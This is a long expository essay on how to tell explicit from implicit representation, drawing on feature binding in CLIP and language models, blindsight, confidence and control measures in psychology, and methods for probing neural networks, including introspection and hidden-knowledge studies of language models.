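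The vector for a red cube could be just the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube", in which case CLIP would be a bag of words after all. To check this, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors for the separate concepts from the image embeddings and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy for concepts fell from 94 to 5 per cent, but accuracy for objects fell only from 96 to 85. So the embedding contains something specific to red cubes beyond the vectors for "red" and "cube". However, an encoder with random weights showed a similar pattern at lower accuracy, with accuracy for objects falling from 71 to 66 per cent. Nothing in an untrained network has the function of indicating red cubes, so the pattern by itself can't show that CLIP has a state with that function.

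CLIP also seems to have no general rule for combining a colour with a shape. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes but rarely the right objects. For images, accuracy on objects never exceeded 20 per cent. CLIP behaves as if it had memorised each combination separately, which may be why its two encoders learned different codes.

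A single state for "red cube" resembles Dienes and Perner's undivided state for "bachelor". It indicates that a scene contains a red cube, but not which object it is, and it would indicate the same thing if there were two. Being a red cube is a more specific property than being red, but it is still a property. Decoding "red cube" from a single embedding is therefore not enough to show that the system has attributed redness to an individual.

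Models of this type can learn a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small two-encoder models from scratch on artificial scenes. Models trained on enough different objects recognised nearly all of the objects left out of training. With 400 possible objects, about half had to be included in training, and with 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was often enough. The successful models seemed to multiply concepts as well as add them. Multiplying can distinguish scenes that pair the same colours and shapes differently. For example, if red is 1, blue 2, cube 3 and sphere 5, a red cube and a blue sphere give 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, whereas a blue cube and a red sphere give 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Only adding the numbers gives 11 for both scenes.

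*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) supports the view that CLIP's problem is mainly in its training. It shows that suitable embeddings exist, which rules out a general proof that two-encoder models cannot bind. It also shows that training on web captions barely rewards binding. Such models can nest one combination inside another only to a limited depth.

### Binding by location

A single embedding has to describe a whole scene, but many vision models also keep a separate state for each patch of the picture. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information about combinations each kind of state contains. Let O be the list of which combinations are present in a picture, and Z the network's state. The binding information is

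B(Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the combinations before looking at the network's state, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, suppose every picture contains either a white cat and a black dog or a black cat and a white dog, equally often. H(O) is one bit. A network that registers only white, black, cat and dog leaves the whole bit uncertain, so its binding information is zero.

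Huang and colleagues tested a vision model called DINOv2 on pictures of 18 coloured shapes, for which H(O) was 39.9 bits. Probes on the model's summary of the whole picture recovered about 19 bits, or 48.5 per cent, while probes on the patches recovered 92.2 per cent. A linear probe on the summary recovered only 5.7 bits, nearly all of it about which colours and shapes were present. It therefore recovered almost nothing about which colour went with which shape, although a probe that could multiply pairs of numbers recovered much more.

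The successful probe learned to give most weight to the patch that contained the object. A colour and a shape in the same patch go together because they share a location, much as attention to a location binds features in Treisman and Gelade's theory. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also finds binding information with probes that focus on part of an image. Models that answer questions about pictures usually receive all the patches, which gives them more information than CLIP's matching score uses. But Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which such models made errors resembling illusory conjunctions. Asked about one square of a grid, a model reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining the contents of two neighbouring squares. It made far fewer such errors when researchers showed it each square as a separate image.

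Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show what can be decoded but not whether the model uses it. Their measure also concerns which combinations are present, so it doesn't require a marker for each individual, just as the "red cube" state doesn't.

### Binding identifiers in language models

A language model faces the same problem with facts in a text. To answer where Bob lives after processing "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok", it has to connect Bob to Bangkok, not just represent that the text mentions both people and both cities. In work first released in 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt investigated how Pythia and LLaMA models solved this problem.

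They proposed that the model tags each name and each city with a binding identifier, a vector that it adds to the word's content:

Alice + a₁, Paris + c₁, Bob + a₂, Bangkok + c₂

The tags a₁ and c₁ are partners, as are a₂ and c₂. When the question mentions Bob, the model finds Bob's tag, retrieves the city with the partner tag and answers "Bangkok". The tags carry no information about people or cities, so the same ones can work for any pair of facts.

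Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the tags. They estimated the difference between c₁ and c₂ by averaging over many texts, then added it to the state for one city and subtracted it from the state for the other. The model then tended to answer that Bob lived in Paris, although its states still held the content for the same two cities. They also found that a tag kept its effect when they changed the model's information about the words' positions in the text.

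Later work found that this is only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks. Models often retrieved an item by its place in the sequence of facts, for example as part of the second pair, but this became unreliable in the middle of a long list. There, they relied more on two other mechanisms. One finds an item by the word it is paired with, and the other uses a direct pointer to the item.

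The tags are a good candidate for explicit predication because they are separate states that link a property to an individual, and changing them changes the answer as predicted. The experiment also partly supports Perner and Dienes, who doubt that a marker for the individual could affect behaviour without any information about properties. Changing only the tag changes the answer, but only because the model can use the tag to find a city. A tag with nothing to retrieve would presumably do very little.

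### Reading out whole facts

Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used these tags in 2024 to build propositional probes. A propositional probe is meant to recover the fact that Bob lives in Bangkok, whereas an ordinary probe might find only that the states for a text contain "Bob" and "Bangkok". The method first uses a separate probe for each category, such as names, countries and occupations, to identify the words in that category. It then compares the parts of the states that contain the tags, and pairs each name with the item whose tag matches best. The probes were trained on simple texts made from templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The method depends on a fixed list of categories and possible values, so it can't discover kinds of facts outside that list.

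The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why whole facts matter. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He adds that even the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. In Dienes and Perner's terms, a propositional probe tests for predication, and factuality would need a further test. A probe that recovers "Bob lives in Bangkok" from a story might do so whether the model treats the story as true or as fiction.

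### Findings that would favour each view

To support the hierarchy, an experimenter could flash two coloured letters and look for people who know there was something blue but have no information about which letter it was. These people would have to perform at chance on direct questions about the letter and its rough location, and on indirect tests like the one Wojciulik and Kanwisher gave RM. If people who know there was something blue always have some information about where it was, that would favour Westerberg and Marsolek's view, or at least the version on which a place counts as an individual.

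The two views also make different predictions about language models. A researcher could erase the tag from "Bangkok" and ask the model whether the text mentions Bangkok and who lives there. If the model still answers the first question but only guesses at the second, it has the property without the link. If it fails at both, it can't use the property without the tag, as Westerberg and Marsolek would expect.

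*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test for models that answer questions about pictures. Given a row of people, the model has to name the colour worn by the person at a certain position or give the position of the person wearing a certain colour. These questions resemble the naming and pointing games, except that both involve several individuals. A model that always answered correctly when shown one person, but mixed up neighbours' colours in a row, would fit the hierarchy better, because it could name a colour but not reliably attach it to one person among several.

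Evidence for Barber would have to come from how people track individual objects. An experimenter could have people follow a few objects chosen for their colour, without mentioning the colour, and later ask what the objects had in common. If people can still point to each object but can't say that they were all red, and indirect tests find no trace of the colour either, then colour determined which objects they followed even though they have no state that represents it. Perner and Dienes could still say that people distinguished the objects by their positions. To test that claim, researchers would need a case in which people follow an object without any usable information about where it is.

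## Whether the system attributes its answer to the event it was asked about

The individual that has a property can be an event, such as the flash of a word, or an object. According to Dienes and Perner, a person can say which word an experimenter flashed without any state that stands for the flash. They think this happens in subliminal perception, in which things too faint or brief to report still affect what people say and do.

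On this account, flashing "butter" puts a person into a state that means "butter" but leaves no record that a word appeared. If the experimenter asks which word it was and she answers sincerely, she says she didn't see one. If the experimenter tells her to guess, she can say whatever comes to mind first, just as she would if asked to name a milk product, and the flash has made "butter" more likely to come to mind. Allowing her to guess therefore turns a direct test into an indirect one.

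In their 1999 article, Dienes and Perner refused to equate performance on a test with a type of knowledge. A direct question measures knowledge of an event only if people answer in good faith, naming a word only when they believe it was the one flashed on that trial. A person who picks the right one of four colour words 40 per cent of the time might never know that a word appeared, or she might know the word on one trial in five and guess at random on the rest.

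Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle suggested comparing direct tests, which mention the event, with indirect tests, which don't. A state that represents only the property can influence both, so people who do better on the direct test presumably have some record of the event itself. This inference requires both tests to depend on the same fact. In 1995, Gabrieli and colleagues described a patient with damage to the right occipital lobe who did well on direct tests of memory and poorly on indirect ones. This seems impossible if a direct test requires everything that an indirect test requires and more. Perner and Dienes answer that the patient had lost only the benefit of having seen a word's visual form, and still benefited from having heard it or thought about its meaning. The direct test depended on which words were on a list, while the indirect test depended on what the words looked like.

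### "Was there a word?" and "Which word was it?"

In experiments published in 1983, Anthony Marcel showed people either a word or a blank field, followed by a pattern that masked it. As he shortened the time before the mask, people first lost the ability to say whether there had been a word. They could still do better than chance at picking which of two other words was closer to it in appearance or meaning.

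A year later, Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle reported results that seemed to conflict with Marcel's. They flashed one of four colour words and had people name the colour of a patch. A word that didn't match the patch slowed people down, but not when the flashes were so brief that people picked the right word only 25 per cent of the time. At slightly longer durations, people believed they were guessing but picked the right word more often than chance, and the words affected their speed. Tzelgov, Porat and Henik later found the same pattern with eight words.

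Dienes and Perner can explain both sets of results by the questions the experimenters asked. Marcel asked whether there had been a word, which a person can't answer from a state that means only "butter". Cheesman and Merikle asked which of four words it had been, which a person can answer by naming the first colour that comes to mind. If she fails even at this, she probably has no state for the colour, so nothing could slow her down.

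Reporting that the word was "red" on a certain trial means, in part, reporting that there was a word, so Westerberg and Marsolek thought that the two questions require the same content. But a person who says the first colour that comes to mind may attribute it to the trial only afterwards, by inference. Perner and Dienes add that this inference ("I guess the word could have been blue") can make her conscious of the word even though she perceived it unconsciously.

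The two questions could also differ in difficulty for a reason unrelated to missing content. A person choosing between four colours can compare how strongly each one comes to mind. To say whether there was a word, she needs a criterion for how strongly one must come to mind, because a word may come to mind even after a blank. If she is cautious, she will often say no after a real word. An experimenter could test this explanation by presenting two intervals, only one of which contains a word, and asking which one contained it. The choice doesn't depend on how cautious she is, but she still has to connect the word with an interval. Researchers have run tests of this kind on people with blindsight.

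### Guessing and judging in blindsight

The most studied person with blindsight, known as G.Y., lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right, and when asked to report flashes there, he almost always says he saw nothing. Yet when experimenters make him choose a direction, he can tell which way something there is moving, in some conditions almost without error.

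In 1993, Marcel compared how accurately G.Y. detected a light when he guessed and when he gave a firm judgement. G.Y. was more accurate when he guessed. Greater willingness to say yes wouldn't explain this, because it would have led him to report more lights that weren't there as well as more that were, leaving his sensitivity unchanged. One explanation, from Dienes and Perner's theory, is that a guess can rely on a state that represents only "light", while a firm judgement requires him to represent that a light appeared just then.

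In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey compared two kinds of test. In one, G.Y. answered yes or no when asked whether a stimulus had appeared. In the other, a forced choice, he had to say which of two intervals had contained a stimulus. Signal detection theory predicts how well a person should do on one test from their performance on the other. People with normal vision performed as predicted, but for stationary stimuli in his blind field, G.Y. did better on the forced choice than his yes-or-no answers predicted.

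This result is harder for Dienes and Perner to explain than Marcel's. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips distinguishes the two-interval test from "forced-response" tests, in which a person sees one stimulus and says, for example, whether it is horizontal or vertical. A forced response is like the naming game, and G.Y. could give one using a state that represents only the property. The two-interval test is like the pointing game, with intervals in place of animals. A state that represented only "light" would be the same whether the light came first or second, so G.Y. has to keep track of which interval the light belonged to. He might do this indirectly, for example by choosing the second interval if the trace of the light still seems fresh. But if he does better on the test that requires him to place the light in time, failing to link the light to the event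 can't be the main reason he so often says no.

### Whether caution explains blindsight

Phillips argues that people with blindsight consciously see things in their blind field, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. The idea has a long history. In 1898, Boris Sidis reported that people who complained they couldn't make out distant characters could still guess them, and he inferred that everyone has a second, hidden self. Charles Eriksen and other psychologists later proposed a simpler explanation, that people saw the characters faintly, well enough to improve their guesses but not well enough to say they had seen anything.

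Azzopardi and Cowey's own data partly support Phillips. They found that G.Y. was extremely cautious when he had to say yes or no, and nearly unbiased in the forced choice. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity on the two tests agreed as the theory predicts, so caution could explain why he denied seeing things he could detect. Only stationary stimuli produced a gap in sensitivity that caution alone can't explain.

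For those results, Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's 2001 suggestion that a person's criterion may vary from trial to trial. Suppose G.Y.'s sensitivity is 2, and on half the trials he says yes if the evidence is more than one standard deviation above the average for a blank, but on the other half only if it is more than four above. He would then say yes to about 43 per cent of the lights and 8 per cent of the blanks. A researcher who assumed that his criterion was constant would calculate a sensitivity of only about 1.2. An unstable criterion wouldn't lower his measured sensitivity in the forced choice, which doesn't require a criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous ones in a way that fits this explanation. It might also account for Marcel's result, if G.Y.'s criterion is steadier when he guesses than when he gives a firm judgement.

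Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that this leaves the main question open, because it doesn't explain why G.Y.'s criterion is strict or unstable. They distinguish a response criterion, which determines when a person says yes, from a perceptual criterion, which determines when activity in the visual system produces an experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet we don't see a faint elephant each time. If damage to the visual cortex raises the perceptual criterion, G.Y. may say no because he sees nothing. His answers alone can't show which criterion is responsible, because rewarding someone for saying no would have the same effect on the usual measures.

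Jin and Glickfeld (2019) provide evidence that some shifts in criterion start in perception. They used light to change the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, which made the mice more or less ready to report a stimulus with little effect on their sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably from one trial to the next, too quickly for the mice to have adopted a new policy about when to respond. This supports the claim that a perceptual criterion exists, but not the claim that G.Y.'s has moved.

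Persaud and colleagues (2011) provide stronger evidence from a study of G.Y. They showed weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so he wasn't generally more cautious about the blind side. But his high bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were right. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he was doing well overall but couldn't tell on which trials.

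Phillips answers that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lit lamp that a traffic light means stop, and someone who can't see shapes can tell from the lamp's colour. They are equally accurate, but their experiences differ. Similarly, in an experiment by Lau and Passingham, people identified a shape equally well whether a mask followed it after 33 or 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Jannati and Di Lollo later pointed out that at the shorter delay the shape and the mask fuse into one object. People can work out the shape from the fused object and still hesitate to say that they saw it.

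G.Y.'s reports also depend on the wording of the question. Stoerig and Barth found that he reported stimuli across most of his blind field when they asked whether he was "aware" of something instead of whether he "saw" it. Phillips takes this as a sign of degraded experience. Michel and Lau suspect that people with blindsight learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and infer from them that something is there. They mention a patient who reported awareness on more than half of trials but performed at chance on four of five tasks, so the reported awareness can't have been of the features those four tasks tested.

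Michel and Lau also ask why a person would apply such different criteria to the two sides, when experiments show that people with normal vision find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. And if G.Y.'s experiences were only unfamiliar, one would expect him to have learned to use them after years of testing. Phillips can answer the first point, because on his view the two sides look different to G.Y., but the second is harder to explain. However, Michel and Lau have no independent measure of where G.Y.'s perceptual criterion lies.

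Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) argues that researchers should assume that all perception is conscious until the evidence shows otherwise. Dienes and Perner's definition of explicit representation doesn't require settling where that burden lies. Both sides accept that something in G.Y. varies with the stimulus and guides his choices, so both can agree that he explicitly represents some of the stimulus's properties.

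The same problem arises with monkeys. Cowey and Stoerig (1995) trained monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side to touch lights, and the monkeys could do this even when the lights were in the blind field. When they could also press a button to indicate that there was no light, they pressed it for lights in the blind field. This looks like G.Y.'s denial, and two of Dienes and Perner's critics took it as evidence that the monkeys represented their own seeing. Perner and Dienes suggest a simpler interpretation, that the monkeys may have learned to press the button whenever nothing shiny appeared, and lights in the blind field may not have looked shiny to them.

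### Confidence as a measure

Researchers often test whether people know that they know something by asking how confident they are in each answer. In experiments on artificial grammars, people can sort strings of letters better than chance even when they say they are guessing. Sometimes they are no more accurate when they are confident than when they aren't. Dienes and Perner treat both results as evidence that people have knowledge without representing it as knowledge.

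These measures concern the person's relation to the fact, such as whether she takes herself to know it or to be guessing. They can't show whether she has attributed the property to the event. She might represent "butter" as the word on the last flash and still regard this as a guess. So someone who does better than chance while claiming to guess may not have linked the word to the event, or may have linked it and lack only the thought that she knows.

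The first measure depends on what people mean by guessing. If a person calls everything short of certainty a guess, some of her "guesses" will rest on knowledge that she is aware of having. Phillips sees the same caution in G.Y., though there the question is about a light rather than about knowledge. A researcher can define a guess as no better than a coin toss, but people may still apply the definition differently. Dienes and Perner think people's theories about their own minds partly make up the awareness that researchers are trying to measure, so they don't regard these differences as a mere nuisance.

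The second measure, the absence of a correlation between confidence and accuracy, works only if people are in different states of knowledge on different trials. Otherwise their confidence would have no differences to track. Dienes and Perner check this by giving people the same string several times. People answer some strings the same way each time and answer others "grammatical" only half the time, so their state of knowledge seems to differ between strings. If their confidence doesn't vary accordingly, they don't know which state they are in. But an experiment with few trials may miss a weak correlation, and even a true zero wouldn't show that none of the knowledge was conscious, because a person who knows the answer will sometimes also give a high rating, and on those trials she may be aware of knowing it.

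A positive correlation is no easier to interpret. Allwood, Granhag and Johansson found that confidence and accuracy were unrelated after the usual amount of training, but matched well after people had seen many more strings. They doubted that people's knowledge had changed in kind. Dienes and Perner reply that the match may have come from a conscious inference. A person asked for the capital of a country might notice that a name came to her quickly and conclude that she must know it. Her confidence then tracks her accuracy, but she has inferred that she knows, as an observer would. Similarly, a driver who swerves without knowing why may work out that he must have seen a truck, and a person with blindsight may infer that he is seeing because the experimenter tells him he keeps being right. Dienes and Perner hold that none of these inferences makes the original state conscious.

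People might be fully aware of knowing that a string is grammatical, yet entirely unaware of the knowledge of the grammar that led them to that answer. Their confidence in individual answers measures only whether they are aware of knowing that the string is grammatical.

Some measures of confidence don't require language. In a study by Clements and Perner, children heard a story about a character who doesn't know that someone has moved an object. At about three, most children looked towards the place where the character would wrongly search, but when asked where he would go, they pointed to the object's new location. Ruffman and colleagues found that the children gave no chance to the place they had looked at, so the correct expectation guided their eyes without affecting what they took to be true.

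For animals, the obvious test is whether they avoid difficult trials. Dolphins do, but Perner and Dienes point out that uncertainty may be unpleasant, so a dolphin could avoid it without representing that it is uncertain. They propose training an animal to press different levers for events that happen with different frequencies, and seeing whether it uses the same levers to rate how likely a single event is. This would be better evidence, though an animal might learn to associate the levers with its own hesitation.

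### Control as a measure

A task that requires deliberate control seems to test the link to an event more directly. Suppose an experimenter flashes "butter" and asks a person to complete "but–" with any word except the one flashed. If she says "butter" more often than people who saw no flash, the word has influenced her, but she has failed to treat it as the word to avoid. Larry Jacoby described this as setting one influence against another, and researchers call the reasoning opposition logic.

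Persaud and Cowey (2008) gave G.Y. a task of this sort. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to say where it had *not* appeared. As the contrast increased, he improved on his good side but got worse on his blind side. At high contrast on the blind side, he chose the pattern's actual location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64 per cent). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he couldn't have processed the location consciously, because if he had, he would have avoided it.

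Phillips thinks caution explains this too. G.Y. might choose the place with the stronger signal unless he sees the pattern, and the other place if he does. If he almost never counts anything in the blind field as seeing, he will give nearly the same answers under both instructions. This explanation is plausible, but the rule would be an odd one to adopt, since he could have done better by always choosing the place with the weaker signal. Phillips also raises a problem for the rival view. If unconscious information can guide these slow, voluntary choices, it is unclear why it can't guide a choice of the other place.

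Dienes and three colleagues reported in 1995 that people learning artificial grammars could control knowledge they didn't seem to know they had. People studied strings from one grammar and then strings from another. The experimenters then told them to pick out only the strings that followed one of the two. They did so better than chance, and were no more likely to accept strings from the other grammar than strings that broke the rules of both. They could do this even when they believed they were guessing, so their knowledge was explicit when judged by control but implicit when judged by confidence.

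Perner and Dienes resolve the conflict by dividing the knowledge into two parts. To use one grammar and not the other, a person must be able to select it, and she could do so by recalling a few of the strings she studied while learning it. These memories are explicit, and recalling them activates whatever else she learned at the same time, which can remain implicit. So control over a body of knowledge doesn't show that everything in it is explicit.

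Response times might help show whether people rely on a feeling of familiarity. If they do, they should accept familiar strings faster. But Dienes and Perner's commentators Bibby and Underwood pointed out that this test can fail with two grammars, because a person might check every string against both and take about the same time for each answer. Perner and Dienes agree, and recommend testing response times with a single grammar.

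Two other commentators, John Vokey and Philip Higham, thought that researchers should define implicit and explicit knowledge by control and stop relying on dissociations, in which one measure changes while another doesn't. Their proposal is appealing because a dissociation between two tests may only mean that one test is more sensitive, or that people answer it more cautiously. Opposition logic uses one kind of response throughout and varies only what the person is trying to do.

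Perner and Dienes reply that opposition logic itself depends on dissociations. To see why, suppose that people complete a word stem with the earlier word 70 per cent of the time when they try to use it, and 30 per cent of the time when they try to avoid it. Let C be the chance that deliberate recall produces the word, and A the chance that it comes to mind automatically. If the two are independent, as Jacoby assumed, then

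C + A(1 − C) = 0.7 and A(1 − C) = 0.3

which gives C = 0.4 and A = 0.5. But suppose instead that a word people can deliberately recall always comes to mind automatically as well. Then A = 0.7 and A − C = 0.3. C is still 0.4, but A is now 0.7.

These two results alone can't show which assumption is right. An experimenter might therefore distract people while they study, which should weaken deliberate recall and leave the automatic influence unchanged. If the two percentages change to 55 and 45, the first set of equations gives C = 0.1 and A = 0.5, so only C has changed. The second set gives C = 0.1 and A = 0.55, so both have fallen. The first result matches the prediction, which favours Jacoby's assumption, but this evidence is a dissociation. Vokey and Higham can still say that the distinction is about control, as long as they accept that measuring control takes this kind of evidence, which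 they wanted to replace.

### Sentence probabilities and prompted judgements

Researchers can test a language model's grammar indirectly by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. They can also test it directly by asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, which requires the model to attribute a property to that sentence.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used the direct test on three OpenAI models and found that their answers were often wrong and biased towards "correct". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, used the same materials but compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences in matched pairs. The grammatical sentence nearly always had the higher probability. The models' bias towards "correct" is the opposite of G.Y.'s caution, but it can hide sensitivity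 in the same way.

The gap may also arise because answering a question about grammar requires more than predicting words. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy found that answers to prompts agreed less with a model's probabilities the more the prompted task differed from predicting the next word. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about the sentence's grammar.

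A correct answer also doesn't show that the model has consulted its own probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Prompting the models and using their probabilities both gave accurate judgments of grammaticality, but a model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. If the model were reporting on its own states, we would expect its answers to fit those states best. It may instead judge the sentence afresh, as another model or a person would. It could still be attributing grammaticality to the sentence, since knowing that a sentence is grammatical doesn't require knowing how probable one finds it.

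Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the subliminal "butter". Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's internal state, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about. A model that only mentioned the concept would be like a person who names butter as a milk product. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective injection strength, and almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. Injection didn't make them more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

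The low rate of success could mean that the models usually had no information that anything had happened to them, or that they had some but were cautious about reporting it. A strict criterion for reporting would produce the combination of few false alarms and many misses. A two-interval test would help distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter would inject a concept while the model processes one of two passages, then ask which passage it was. If a model usually picked the right passage but said no when asked about each one separately, it would have linked the disturbance to an event it denied noticing.

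## What decoding internal states can establish

A system's answers may not reflect all the information in its internal states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe on its internal states gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one about 96 per cent of the time.

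The main reason to use probes is that they work on the states that come before the answer, so their results don't depend on how willing the system is to say yes. A cautious person may deny seeing a light that guides her guesses, and a model may say "yes" to everything.

A simple probe may also show that information is in a form that later processing could use. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe on each layer of several image-recognition networks. A layer can't contain more information about the picture than the layers it is computed from, yet the probes did better on later layers. In one network, ResNet-50, they misclassified 94 per cent of pictures after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's code. The printout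 contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion quickly enough to escape.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists often prefer linear probes because these compute a weighted sum, which resembles what the next brain region could compute. They add that the resemblance is imperfect. Single neurons and most layers of a language model can combine their inputs non-linearly, so later processing may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

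### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs labelled with the property of interest, runs the system on them and records its state at a chosen layer. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the system's, until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as possible. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs that weren't used to train it.

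The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in any feature the probe might learn instead of the property being studied. Villuri and colleagues used 30 argument patterns, each written out for 20 topics. If the same pattern had appeared in both training and testing, the probe might have learned something about that pattern instead of validity in general. So they trained the probe on 29 patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. They also chose which layer to probe without using the test pattern, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

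Doing better than chance is a low standard for a probe. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a good score needn't reflect anything the network has learned. Villuri and colleagues therefore compared their probe with methods that used only the text. Counting the words shared by the conclusion and the premises ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 76 per cent of the time, and a separate text encoder did so 64 per cent of the time.

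A more powerful probe may find more information, but it may also compute more of that information itself. With enough examples, a complex probe might recognise faces from the output of the retina, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises faces. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) nevertheless argues for complex probes, since a weak probe may underestimate how much information the states contain. Ivanova and colleagues think the choice should depend on the question. Researchers can use any probe to find out whether information is present, but to find out whether later processing could use it, they need a reason to think that the probe resembles that processing.

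### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

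| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real categories. But the large non-linear probe could learn almost any assignment of categories to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

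Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise labels of either kind.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* questions why a good probe should be bad at memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probes did much worse on the control task's random labels when the language model had random weights, so accuracy on that task depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. A probe can't memorise a label for each word unless the states allow it to tell the words apart, so low selectivity may mean that words are easy to identify rather than that the probe is too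 powerful.

High selectivity also does not by itself show that a representation encodes the property being probed, because real categories follow patterns that random ones lack. Words for physical things are mostly nouns, for example, so a probe that picks up meaning will do better on the real categories even if the states contain nothing specifically about grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore overinterprets high selectivity when it says that it indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property.

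Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the probe. They predict a model's states from features that include word meaning and grammar, then leave out one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If leaving out grammar made no difference, the states would contain nothing about it beyond what the words already convey. In the text and speech models they studied, leaving out either grammar or vocabulary made the prediction worse.

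Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could do this partly by detecting a state's position in the chain, if success is more common at some positions. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn only how success rates vary by position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls.

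None of these controls shows that a decodable property has a function in the system. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where one property never varied. Learning the property couldn't have helped the models with their task, but probes could still decode it. A network may pass on information about its input simply because nothing removes it. By Dienes and Perner's definition, such information isn't explicitly represented, however accurate the probe is.

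### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether language models know more facts than they express. They measured knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to a question and counting how often a scoring method S ranks the correct one higher:

K = (number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (total number of pairs)

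Each pair is in effect a forced choice. K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

Gekhman and colleagues compared "external" scores, which use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, with an "internal" score from a linear probe on the model's hidden states. The external scores were the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. If the probe's K was significantly higher than the best external K, they said the model had hidden knowledge.

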